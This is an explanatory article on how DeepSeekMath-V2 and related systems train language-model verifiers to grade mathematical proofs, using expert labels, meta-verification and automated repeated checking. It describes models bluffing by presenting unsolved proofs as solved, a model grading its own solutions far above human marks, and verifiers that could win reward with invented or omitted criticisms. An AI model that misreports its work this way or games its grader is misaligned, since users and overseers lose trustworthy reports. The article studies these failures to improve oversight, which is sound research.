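# Training proof verifiers on labels produced by large amounts of automated checking

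## What it takes to grade a mathematical proof

A mathematical proof is an argument from a problem's assumptions to its conclusion, in which each step must follow from what came before. Large language models can now write proofs, and developers improve them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an attempt, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring is the hard part for proofs, because human experts are slow and a second language model is fast but makes mistakes. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2. DeepSeek trained the model's grader partly on labels that no person had assigned, which it derived from the results of many automated checks on each new proof.

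### A proof with a hole in it

Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, in ordinary language with symbols mixed in, which no program can check mechanically. Here is a short one.

> **Claim.** If p is a prime number greater than 3, then 24 divides p² − 1.
>
> **Proof.** Write p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, both factors are even, so 4 divides the product. Of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1, one is a multiple of 3, and it isn't p, so 3 divides the product. The product is also even, so 6 divides it. Since 4 and 6 both divide p² − 1, so does 4 × 6 = 24.

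The claim is true and the last step is wrong. The number 12 is a multiple of 4 and of 6, and it is not a multiple of 24. Multiplying two divisors together is legitimate when they have no common factor, and 4 and 6 share a factor of 2. All the argument has established is that 12 divides p² − 1. (The repair is easy: of two consecutive even numbers, one is a multiple of 4, so 8 divides the product, and 8 and 3 have no common factor.)

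A reader can easily miss this on a single reading. Someone who tests the claim on 5, 7 and 11 gets 24, 48 and 120 and sees nothing wrong. The bad step also has the same form as a valid one ("3 and 8 divide it, so 24 does"), differing only in a condition that the text never mentions. To catch it, the reader has to stop at a sentence that looks routine and ask under what conditions it is true.

Textbooks have gaps of this kind too. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) examines a classic lemma from Lennart Ljung's 1999 textbook on system identification, the field that fits models to measured signals. The printed proof swaps the order of summation in an infinite double sum without comment. The swap requires a condition that doesn't always hold, so under the book's assumptions the result is true only with probability one, although the wording may suggest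 that it holds for every possible noise sequence.

A single wrong step makes a proof invalid, so long proofs are more likely to fail. If each step of a ten-step proof had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole proof would be correct about 60% of the time. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade each step of model-written solutions to recent olympiad problems. More than half of the steps from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

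### Where the reward comes from

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) describes a model trained with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and a grader gives each attempt a reward r. The method computes (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation), then makes attempts with a positive value more likely and attempts with a negative value less likely, with limits on how far one update can go. The group mean serves as the baseline, so there is no need to train a separate model to predict the expected reward. If the model writes eight proofs and the grader gives two of them 1 and six of them 0, the mean is 0.25, the two get about +1.73 and the six get about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, they all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. If all eight proofs are flawed and the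 grader wrongly passes one, that proof gets about +2.65, a stronger push than either good proof got in the first example.

So a lot depends on the grader. The kind that takes the least work compares the attempt's final answer with a known one. This suits contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where each answer is a number. Shao and colleagues credit this method with raising language models from poor to near-perfect results on such contests within a year.

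Answer matching is useless for a problem that begins "prove that", because the question already states the conclusion and every attempt can end with it. An answer-matcher would pass the flawed proof about primes, the repaired proof, and a page containing only the claim.

Even where there is an answer to match, the match can reward bad reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers from two models trained on final-answer rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then judged the reasoning, and each annotation went through three rounds of review. The percentages in the paper give these counts:

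| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right (grader accepts) | 58 | 59 (false accepts) |
| Final answer wrong (grader rejects) | 0 (false rejects) | 29 |

A false accept is a flawed proof or solution that the grader passes as correct, and a false reject is a correct one that it marks as flawed. Here the answer-matcher made no false rejects, but it accepted 59 of the 88 flawed solutions. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the models got 13 answers right, and the graders found none of the 13 solutions sound. The standard was strict, since one unjustified step made a solution flawed, so some of the 59 may be good ideas with incomplete support. The models also date from early 2025. Still, a reward based on answer-matching would score the 58 sound solutions and these 59 flawed ones the same, so it can't show whether the reasoning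 is sound.

A model can produce a correct answer without an argument that supports it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such failures into six types. In the most serious type, the solution jumps to the correct result, which the paper attributes to the model recalling the answer and bypassing the reasoning.

A formal proof is at the other extreme. The author writes both the statement and the argument as code, in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, regardless of who or what wrote the code. The proof about primes would fail at its last line. Mathlib, Lean's library of standard mathematics, has a lemma for multiplying two divisors, but it requires a proof that they have no common factor, and no such proof exists for 4 and 6. Mejari and colleagues give a similar example with division. Lean defines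 y/0 as 0, so their formula for recovering an unknown quantity by dividing by φ is false when φ = 0, and Lean accepts the proof only once the author adds the hypothesis that φ is nonzero.

Lean's check of a formal proof is close to an ideal reward. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of Lean statements, with the result of Lean's check as feedback. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to reward each proof command as well as the whole proof. For reasoning in ordinary language, developers have needed large datasets of labelled steps to get step-by-step rewards.

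Getting the mathematics into Lean is difficult. People have formalized far fewer problems than they have written in ordinary language, so the AlphaProof team had a language model translate about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations may have missed the original meaning. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement can still be proved or disproved, but they matter a lot to anyone who wants the original problem solved. Gaps in Mathlib also led the team to leave olympiad geometry out of its benchmarks.

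Formal proof checking still relies on a fallible judge. *AIProver* (2026), which presents a system for turning informal proofs into Lean, splits the checking in two. Lean certifies that the code is valid and contains no placeholder such as "sorry", a keyword that closes any goal without proving it. A judge decides whether the formal proof follows the informal one without new assumptions. A judge must also decide whether the formal statement is the intended one, which is part of why a kernel-checked proof can still need human review, as with the Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI announced in September 2026.

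The remaining option is to have a language model, called a verifier, read the informal proof and score it. The model that writes the proofs is called the prover. A verifier doesn't need the proof translated into a formal language, and it can work on problems to which nobody knows the answer. But it sometimes accepts wrong proofs and rejects correct ones, and under GRPO these errors make the reward wrong. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as verifiers and found that the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. They combined each verifier's accuracy on correct work and its accuracy on incorrect work in two ways, as a plain average and as a harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is low. A verifier that passes everything is 100% accurate on correct work and 0% accurate on incorrect work, so its plain average is 50% and its harmonic mean is zero.

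A useful verifier accepts proofs that are better on average than the prover's proofs as a whole. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Suppose 30% of a prover's proofs are sound, but 75% of the accepted ones are. The prover can then learn from the accepted proofs. If the verifier accepts everything, the accepted proofs are no better than average and there is no gap. Shao and colleagues argue that models trained on final answers were close to this, since they often accepted incorrect proofs even when the logical flaws were obvious.

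### From grade-school sums to olympiad gold

Until 2024 the standard verifier was a classifier that gave each solution a number. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write a critique and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution was correct. The score was the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separate critiques. One of their test problems concerns two streaming services that cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution being graded treats $10 as the price of the pair and arrives at $8 instead of $16. A classifier scored it 0.999 out of 1, while the generative verifier scored it 0.0015.

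Using the new verifiers to pick the best of several solutions to grade-school problems raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. The verifiers generalized less clearly to harder problems. For a high-school problem with an algebra slip in the solution, the classifier gave a score of 0.827, while the average over critiques was 0.438, which was closer to the right verdict but showed that the critiques disagreed. The problems in this work also had known final answers, which made it easy to label a solution right or wrong.

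Leading models did poorly on the proofs required by the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2025. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave each model four attempts at each of the six problems, starting within hours of the problems' release. Two experienced judges marked each solution out of 7. The best of the eleven models tested, including those added later, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven averaged 2 points or less, and only one of those seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks.

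How the models failed is more informative than their scores. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but nearly every model output presented the problem as solved; the notable exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3. Models checked a pattern on small cases and then asserted it for all cases. In one solution, Claude 3.7 gave an argument for a single coefficient of a polynomial and claimed the result for every coefficient, an error that a quick reader would let pass. Models also boxed an answer at the end of problems that didn't call for one, a habit that Petrov and colleagues attributed to final-answer training. For example, QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the conditions of problem 5, but then boxed the number 2.

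The models available that spring also could not grade the proofs reliably. Petrov and colleagues gave three of them the marking scheme, a verified solution and a sample grading. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while human judges had given them 0.9. A newer model, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but was biased towards solutions from OpenAI models. Using any of these graders as a reward in training would have reinforced bluffing.

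Four months later, at the July 2025 IMO, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they apply to students. The model worked in natural language within the contest's 4.5-hour sessions. A year earlier, AlphaProof and a companion geometry system had reached silver with 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages and the computation took two to three days.

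OpenAI announced the same score, 35, for its own experimental model, but the grading was less independent. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof separately and then agreed on a unanimous score, according to a researcher's statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

At least one company had evidently found a way to reward proofs, but the companies said little about how. Luong and Lockhart mention "novel reinforcement learning techniques" and theorem-proving data. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu says the ability to grade outputs that aren't single answers contributed to the result, but she doesn't explain the method.

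### Who labels the next batch

A proof verifier has to learn from proofs with trusted scores. For olympiad-level work, those scores have come from human experts. Pandit and colleagues spent more than 500 hours of human labour on 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution. They labelled every step and had each annotation reviewed three times, so a single overall score would take less time. But human marking is still far too slow for the number of proofs that training involves. One round of GRPO on 100 problems with eight attempts each produces 800 proofs, and marking them at that rate would take 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person.

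Experts therefore can't supply the reward itself, but they can label a sample of proofs to train a verifier that scores the rest. This works as long as the sample resembles what the prover writes. The resemblance fades during reinforcement learning because the prover stops making the mistakes that the verifier catches, and the remaining flaws are increasingly ones that the verifier misses. The verifier then needs labels on the new proofs, which take the longest to label because the problems are harder and a flaw may be one unstated condition in pages of correct work. Shao and colleagues ran into this in their own training. They first had the verifier write several critiques of each proof to point their experts to possible flaws, and in the last two rounds they removed the experts altogether.

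## How DeepSeekMath-V2 labels proofs by repeated checking

DeepSeek's automatic labels come from a verifier that first learned from human experts how to mark proofs. The quality of these labels depends on what the verifier learned from the experts and on a second model that checks the verifier's criticisms.

### Learning to score from expert marks

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for discussing olympiad mathematics. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. A variant of an earlier DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, wrote the proofs. DeepSeek had not optimized that model for theorem proving, and its proofs tended to be short and full of mistakes, so the team prompted it to revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of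 the proofs from different areas, such as algebra and number theory.

The experts chose among three scores:

- **1** for a complete proof with every step justified
- **0.5** for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap, or one that doesn't address the problem

A proof that cites a published result can't get a 1 unless it also proves that result. The scale is coarser than the seven points used at olympiads, so a proof with one unexplained line and a proof with several small slips both get 0.5.

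The verifier receives the problem, the proof and these scoring rules. It gets no model solution and no marking scheme for the particular problem, a setting called reference-free grading. Its output is an analysis, meaning a written report that goes through the key steps, describes any flaws and ends with a score. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, starting from a model already fine-tuned on mathematical and coding reasoning. The reward for one analysis was

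R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the analysis contains the required phrases and a boxed score, and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave a proof 0, the reward is 1 for an analysis that also gives 0, 0.5 for one that gives 0.5, and 0 for one that gives 1.

This reward doesn't encourage caution. Suppose the verifier can't tell the proofs in some group apart, and 60% of them deserve a score of 1 while 40% deserve 0. Its average reward is 0.6 if it scores them all 1, 0.5 if it scores them all 0.5, and 0.4 if it scores them all 0. Training therefore favours giving every proof in the group a 1, including the 40% that are wrong.

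### Invented flaws and the meta-verifier

A bigger problem is that the reward does not depend on what the analysis says about the proof. Suppose an expert gave 0 to the flawed proof about primes, which multiplied the divisors 4 and 6 to get 24. An analysis could also give it 0 on the grounds that p − 1 might be odd. The analysis would earn the full reward even though its objection is wrong (p is odd, so p − 1 is even) and it misses the real mistake.

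Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability, because a verifier trained this way can give the right score for made-up reasons. Repairing the proof requires the real reasons, whether a person does it or a prover revises its own work in response to criticism.

DeepSeekMath-V2 addresses this problem with a meta-verifier, a model that reads a problem, a proof and an analysis, and judges whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. Experts rated each of the first verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1. The team then trained the meta-verifier to predict those ratings, using the same kind of format and score rewards as for the first verifier.

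The paper's appendix gives the meta-verifier's rules for rating an analysis. An analysis gets 0 if every flaw it reports is unfounded. It gets 0.5 if only some are real, or if all are real but the analysis states something inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't fit them. Otherwise it gets 1. The meta-verifier doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the proof is correct, and an analysis that reports no flaws counts as reasonable even when the proof contains obvious errors.

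DeepSeek then trained the verifier further with the meta-verifier's rating as a third factor:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

For the proof about primes, with an expert score of 0 and the format in order, the published rules give these rewards:

| Flaws that the analysis reports | Score given | R_score (the old reward) | R_meta | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 × 6 error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
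| The 4 × 6 error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the bottom row shows, the meta-verifier gives full marks to an analysis that misses every flaw. The only penalty for a missed flaw therefore comes from R_score, which is only as reliable as the proof's label.

The penalty is also weaker for small flaws. If the expert score is 0.5, an analysis that finds no flaws and scores the proof 1 gets a reward of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An analysis that gives the correct score of 0.5, but adds an invented gap to the real one, also gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. An analysis that gives 0.5 only because of an invented gap gets 0. So a verifier that often misjudges details can do better on proofs with minor gaps by reporting no flaws.

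The team trained this improved verifier on both the expert-rated analyses and the expert-scored proofs, so one model could rate analyses and score proofs. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores were as accurate as before.

The meta-verifier's quality ratings were also part of the reward, so the average would have risen whether the analyses had become more truthful or had only become better at getting high ratings from it. Dropping doubtful objections would also raise the average, since an analysis with no objections can get a 1. If this had led the verifier to pass many flawed proofs, its scores would have become less accurate, but their accuracy did not change. Expert ratings of analyses from before and after the change would show whether the analyses had become more truthful, but the paper reports none.

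### From many checks to one label

The idea for automatic labelling came from two observations that Shao and colleagues say they made while experts were marking new proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. The first was that the more analyses the verifier wrote of a flawed proof, the more likely it was that one of them would identify a real flaw. The second was that experts were doing the meta-verifier's job when they reviewed the flaws the verifier had listed.

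They combined the two into a procedure for labelling a proof without a human grader:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that scores the proof 0 or 0.5, the model writes m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of them support its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses giving the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the label.
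4. If no analysis has been confirmed, the label is 1.
5. In every other case the proof gets no label, and the team discards it or sends it to an expert.

This example applies the procedure with n = 4, m = 3 and k = 2 to three proofs that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p above 3. The check results are invented.

Four analyses score Proof A, the flawed proof that multiplies 4 by 6. Two catch the bad step and give the proof 0. Another calls the same step a minor slip and gives 0.5, and the fourth finds no error and gives 1.

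Proof B is the repaired version, which uses 8 and 3. Three analyses pass it, and one gives it 0 on the grounds that the argument fails when p = 3, a case the claim excludes.

Proof C instead writes p as 6q ± 1, the form of every prime above 3, which gives p² − 1 = 12q(3q ± 1). The proof then uses the fact that q(3q ± 1) is even, without explaining why, to conclude that 24 divides p² − 1. The product is even because either q or 3q ± 1 is even. Three analyses accept the step as obvious, and one gives the proof 0.5 for the missing explanation.

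| | Proof A | Proof B | Proof C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the four analyses | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 |
| Meta-verifications in support | 3 of 3 and 2 of 3 for the zeros; 1 of 3 for the 0.5 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Confirmed analyses at the lowest score | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome | Label 0 | Label 1 | No label |
| Model calls | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

When k = 2, proof C stays unlabelled because a label of 0.5 requires two confirmed analyses and it has only one, which is still enough to rule out a label of 1. With k = 1, it would have received 0.5.

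Checking the three proofs took 27 calls and produced two labels. In general, checking a proof takes n calls plus m more for each analysis that reports a flaw, so it takes at most n(1 + m) calls, which is 16 here. The small training round of 800 proofs described earlier would take at most 12,800 calls, which can run in parallel.

The procedure meta-verifies and counts only analyses that report flaws, which is why three approvals of Proof C couldn't outweigh one confirmed objection. A label of 1 means only that no analysis reported a flaw that meta-verification confirmed. A flawed proof can therefore get a 1 if all n analyses miss the flaw, or if some find it but meta-verification rejects their findings. For a correct proof to get a low label, at least k analyses have to report flaws that aren't there, and a majority of meta-verifications has to confirm each of those analyses.

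Raising n gives the verifier more chances to catch a subtle flaw. How much this helps depends on how often a single analysis catches it. Raising n also makes a stray low score more likely, and one such score can leave a proof unlabelled because the rule uses the lowest score. Suppose a proof has a small gap and four analyses score it 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The meta-verifications reject the 0 and confirm both 0.5s. Under a literal reading of the rule, the proof can't be labelled 0, because that score was rejected, or 0.5, because that isn't the lowest score. It can't be labelled 1 either, because a flaw was confirmed. The proof therefore goes unlabelled, although two confirmed analyses agree on 0.5. Taking the lowest score among the confirmed analyses would avoid this.

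Experts could label the proofs that the checks left unlabelled, but no experts were labelling in the last two iterations, so the team presumably discarded those proofs. That would skew the training data towards proofs on which the checks agree, leaving fewer borderline cases like Proof C.

The labels can train the verifier to do in one analysis what previously took many. Once Proof A is labeled 0, an analysis that passes it receives no reward in training, while one that reports the 4 × 6 error receives the full reward. The next version of the verifier should then catch such errors more often in a single analysis. That makes it a better source of rewards for training the prover, where making 16 calls for every attempt would take too much compute.

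The same mechanism can also make the verifier worse. If all four analyses had missed the error in Proof A, the label would have been 1. Training would then have rewarded analyses for missing the error and penalized any later analysis that caught it. Extra analyses help with flaws that the verifier catches some of the time, but not with kinds of flaw that it misses every time.

### Whether a flaw is easier to check than to find

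The procedure depends on how well the meta-verifier distinguishes real flaws from invented ones. Shao and colleagues say that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that language models can learn to do it from less training data, but they report no measurements that test either claim.

The claim is easy to believe for Proof A. Finding the error requires reading the whole proof skeptically, but checking that 12 is a counterexample takes one line of arithmetic. Any objection that comes with a counterexample is likewise easier to check than to find.

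The objection "this step doesn't follow" is harder to review than a claim of a concrete error. To reject it, the reviewer has to supply the missing argument, which is a small piece of theorem proving, and to confirm it, the reviewer has to be fairly sure that no short argument would work. For Proof C, even a reviewer who knows that q(3q ± 1) is even has to decide how much a proof may leave unsaid. I expect the meta-verifier to be most reliable on concrete errors and least reliable on gaps.

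The idea that criticism is easier to judge than to produce is older than DeepSeek's system, and researchers first tested it on people. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments at OpenAI with models fine-tuned to criticize summaries of short texts. Labellers who saw eight model-written critiques while looking for faults in the summaries found about 50% more faults than those who saw none.

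Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The critiques barely reduced the accuracy of the labellers' own criticisms, of which the writers judged 71% valid with help and 73% without. So the critiques often helped people recognize a flaw they would probably have missed on their own, as DeepSeek's premise requires.

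Other results in the same work are less encouraging. Two labellers comparing critiques agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries. If critiques were much easier to judge than summaries, the labellers should have agreed on them more often, although ranking critiques by helpfulness is a vaguer task than deciding whether one flaw is real. Saunders and colleagues also warn that a misleading critique of good work may look just like a good critique of poor work.

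They also found that their models were better at recognizing a poor summary than at explaining what was wrong with it, and that this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. This is a problem for automatic labelling, which needs an explanation. If an analysis correctly scores a proof 0 but gives the wrong reason, the meta-verifications should reject it, and the flawed proof may be labelled 1.

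Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4, to find bugs. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example.

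It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also to include a false one. Asking a verifier for many analyses of a proof should have a similar effect, so running more of them isn't safe unless the problems they report are filtered.

Having a known bug to compare with helped people do that filtering. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a bug that someone had already described than on whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no such description. Planting flaws in correct proofs would provide both a description and a label without further checking. But McAleese and colleagues note that inserted bugs differ considerably from the mistakes models make naturally. DeepSeek's procedure labels the prover's own mistakes.

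In one of their experiments, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, without running the code. Model-written critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers suspected this was because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique per solution. They did not study what much more computing for the critic would do. DeepSeek's procedure uses its extra computing for the critic and replaces the contractors with a model.

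*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests the premise most directly. It gives mathematical proofs as a motivating example, but its experiments used multiple-choice questions. Thirty-two graduates took turns answering questions, critiquing pairs of other people's answers, and critiquing pairs of those critiques. On mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination, they were right 66% of the time when answering, 82.5% when critiquing answers and 90.6% when critiquing critiques. Each stage took about 15 minutes per question.

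That support is weaker than it looks, because a person at a later stage can draw on all the earlier work. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared the stages at roughly equal total effort, by having several people at an earlier stage vote. Voting raised the accuracy of first-level critiques to 86.6%. Critiques of critiques were still 4 points more accurate, a difference of fewer than three of the 64 questions, and on the four other tests their advantage ranged from nothing to 2.6 points. In those experiments, repeating the first level of criticism gave most of the benefit of adding a second.

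Language models gained even less. On harder Gaokao questions, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B was right 63.3% of the time when answering, 61.7% when criticizing and 64.1% when criticizing critiques. DeepSeek's meta-verifier is a newer model trained for the task on expert ratings, so it may well do better. Still, the result means we can't assume a model has the ability just because people have some of it.

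### The training cycle

DeepSeek trained the verifier and prover over several iterations, using GRPO for both. In each iteration, the team trained the verifier first, then used it as the starting point for the prover. They rewarded the prover for writing proofs that the verifier scored highly, with an added reward for assessing its own work honestly. The team then used the new proofs in the next round of labeling.

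From the second iteration on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills. DeepSeek merged them by rejection fine-tuning, which means generating many outputs from a model, filtering out the bad ones, and training a model to imitate the rest. Shao and colleagues don't describe their filter.

Starting the prover from the verifier gives it some ability to detect flaws before it writes its first proof, but the two are likely to share weaknesses. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw, the prover is unlikely to detect it in its own work, and the reward won't discourage the flaw.

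Human judgement still shapes the automatic labels, because the meta-verifier was trained on expert ratings. But the experts rated analyses written by the initial verifier, and the paper describes no new ratings for later iterations. The analyses that the meta-verifier checked may therefore have become less like its training examples over time, which is the same problem that automatic labelling was meant to correct in the verifier.

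### Missing measurements

The main text gives no values for n, m and k, so readers can't work out from it how much computation each label took or how strict the procedure was. The finished system used 64 analyses per proof when attempting its hardest contest problems, but that was a separate search procedure, so the labelling settings can't be inferred from it. The paper also doesn't report how many proofs the experts scored, or how many the procedure labelled or left out.

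DeepSeekMath-V2 devotes one sentence to the accuracy of the labels, saying that quality checks confirmed they "aligned well with expert judgments". It gives no agreement rate or sample size. Even a high agreement rate would not show that the procedure can tell correct proofs from flawed ones. If 90 of 100 labelled proofs were flawed, a procedure that called every proof flawed would agree with the experts on 90 of them. The most useful number would be the share of proofs labelled 1 in which experts found a flaw, since those labels train the verifier to accept bad proofs. It would also help to know whether the checks covered the discarded proofs, which are probably the hardest to judge.

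Shao and colleagues also did not report a run without the automatic labels. They could have continued training the prover against the last verifier trained on human labels, using the same amount of compute, and compared the results. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the final model's contest scores how much the automatic labels contributed, because it also benefited from the meta-verifier, self-assessment training and extensive search at test time.

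## How a prover is trained to check its own proofs

DeepSeek's prover could repair a proof once a separate verifier had pointed out the flaws. But when Shao and colleagues prompted it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. A prover that accepts its own flawed proofs will stop revising them too early.

Other models have the same weakness. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct the same error when it appears in their own output and when it comes from outside. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the shortfall on their own errors averaged 64.5%. Forcing a model to continue with a word that signals a second thought cut the shortfall by 89.3% on average, with no further training. So these models could often fix their own errors but rarely started looking for them.

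### Checking by prompt alone

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no successful case of a model correcting itself on general tasks with only its own prompted feedback. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. A year later, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got much better olympiad proofs out of existing models by prompting alone. One model acts as both prover and verifier:

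1. The model writes a solution, under a prompt that puts rigour first and allows partial results.
2. It reviews and improves the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per call and almost always ran out during step 1, so step 2 gives it a second allowance.
3. Prompted as a strict grader, it writes a "bug report" on the solution.
4. Optionally, it reviews the report and deletes objections that aren't real.
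5. It revises the solution in response to the report and goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five, and rejects it if serious problems persist.

The bug report sorts problems into critical errors and justification gaps. In the proofs about primes, multiplying 4 by 6 is a critical error, and the verifier should ignore every later step that depends on it. The unexplained claim that q(3q ± 1) is even would be a justification gap. The verifier notes such a gap, assumes the claim is true and checks the rest of the proof. Step 4 has the same function as DeepSeek's meta-verifier, but involves no training for it.

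Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom misses critical errors but sometimes reports gaps that mathematicians wouldn't count as gaps. They did not measure how often either happens.

The pipeline's developers report that it solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, and they published the full proofs as evidence. They compare their score of about 85.7% with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and pick one for human graders. The three models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

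That comparison is uneven because different people judged the two sets of proofs, and Huang and Yang ran their whole procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution. Their first Gemini solutions to problems 1 and 2 also relied on hints to use induction and analytic geometry, respectively. They later solved both without hints, using more compute.

MathArena then ran the pipeline itself on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang released their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena's methods, says that MathArena's own experts marked the solutions to the ten problems. It also warns that contests this small can't reliably rank models. Still, a gain of 37 points is hard to attribute to chance.

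The gain was much smaller on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). Human experts mark each proof from 0 to 7. The basic half consists mainly of rephrased existing problems. The advanced half has 18 new problems by IMO medalists, six altered from IMO 2024 and six taken directly from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The pipeline raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 55.2% to 69.5% on the basic half and from 17.6% to 24.8% on the advanced half. The advanced gain was 15 points out of 210, of which 13 came from the 12 problems based on past contests and only two from the 18 new problems, which were worth 126 points in total.

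Repeated checking can turn a nearly correct proof into a correct one, but it helps little if the model has no workable idea or misreads its own errors every time. DeepSeek tried to improve the model itself.

### A reward for admitting flaws

During training, DeepSeek's prover writes a proof Y followed by a self-analysis Z, which has the same format as the verifier's analyses and ends with the prover's own score, s′. The verifier scores the proof separately and also rates the self-analysis, acting as meta-verifier. The prover's reward is

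R = R_format · (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = R_score(s′, s) · R_meta.

R_Y is s, the verifier's score for the proof, and R_Z is the reward for the self-analysis. R_format, R_score and R_meta work as in the verifier's training, with two changes. R_score = 1 − |s′ − s| compares the prover's score, s′, with the verifier's instead of an expert's, and R_meta is a rating of the prover's self-analysis.

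With the format in order and R_meta equal to 1, the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover scores itself 0 | Prover scores itself 0.5 | Prover scores itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

Suppose the prover writes the flawed proof that multiplies 4 by 6, and the verifier finds the error and scores the proof 0. If the prover scored its own proof 1, its reward is 0. If it scored the proof 0 and identified the bad step, its reward is 0.24. If it scored the proof 0 but based that score on an invented error, its reward is 0 because R_meta is 0. A correct proof that both the prover and the verifier score 1 gets the full reward of 1.

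The proof counts for about three times as much of the reward as the self-analysis. A prover that wrongly scores a correct proof 0 still gets 0.76, compared with 0.24 for accurately reporting that its proof is wrong. So the best strategy is to find and fix errors before giving the final response. The prompt includes the scoring rules and an explicit instruction to revise until the model can make no further progress.

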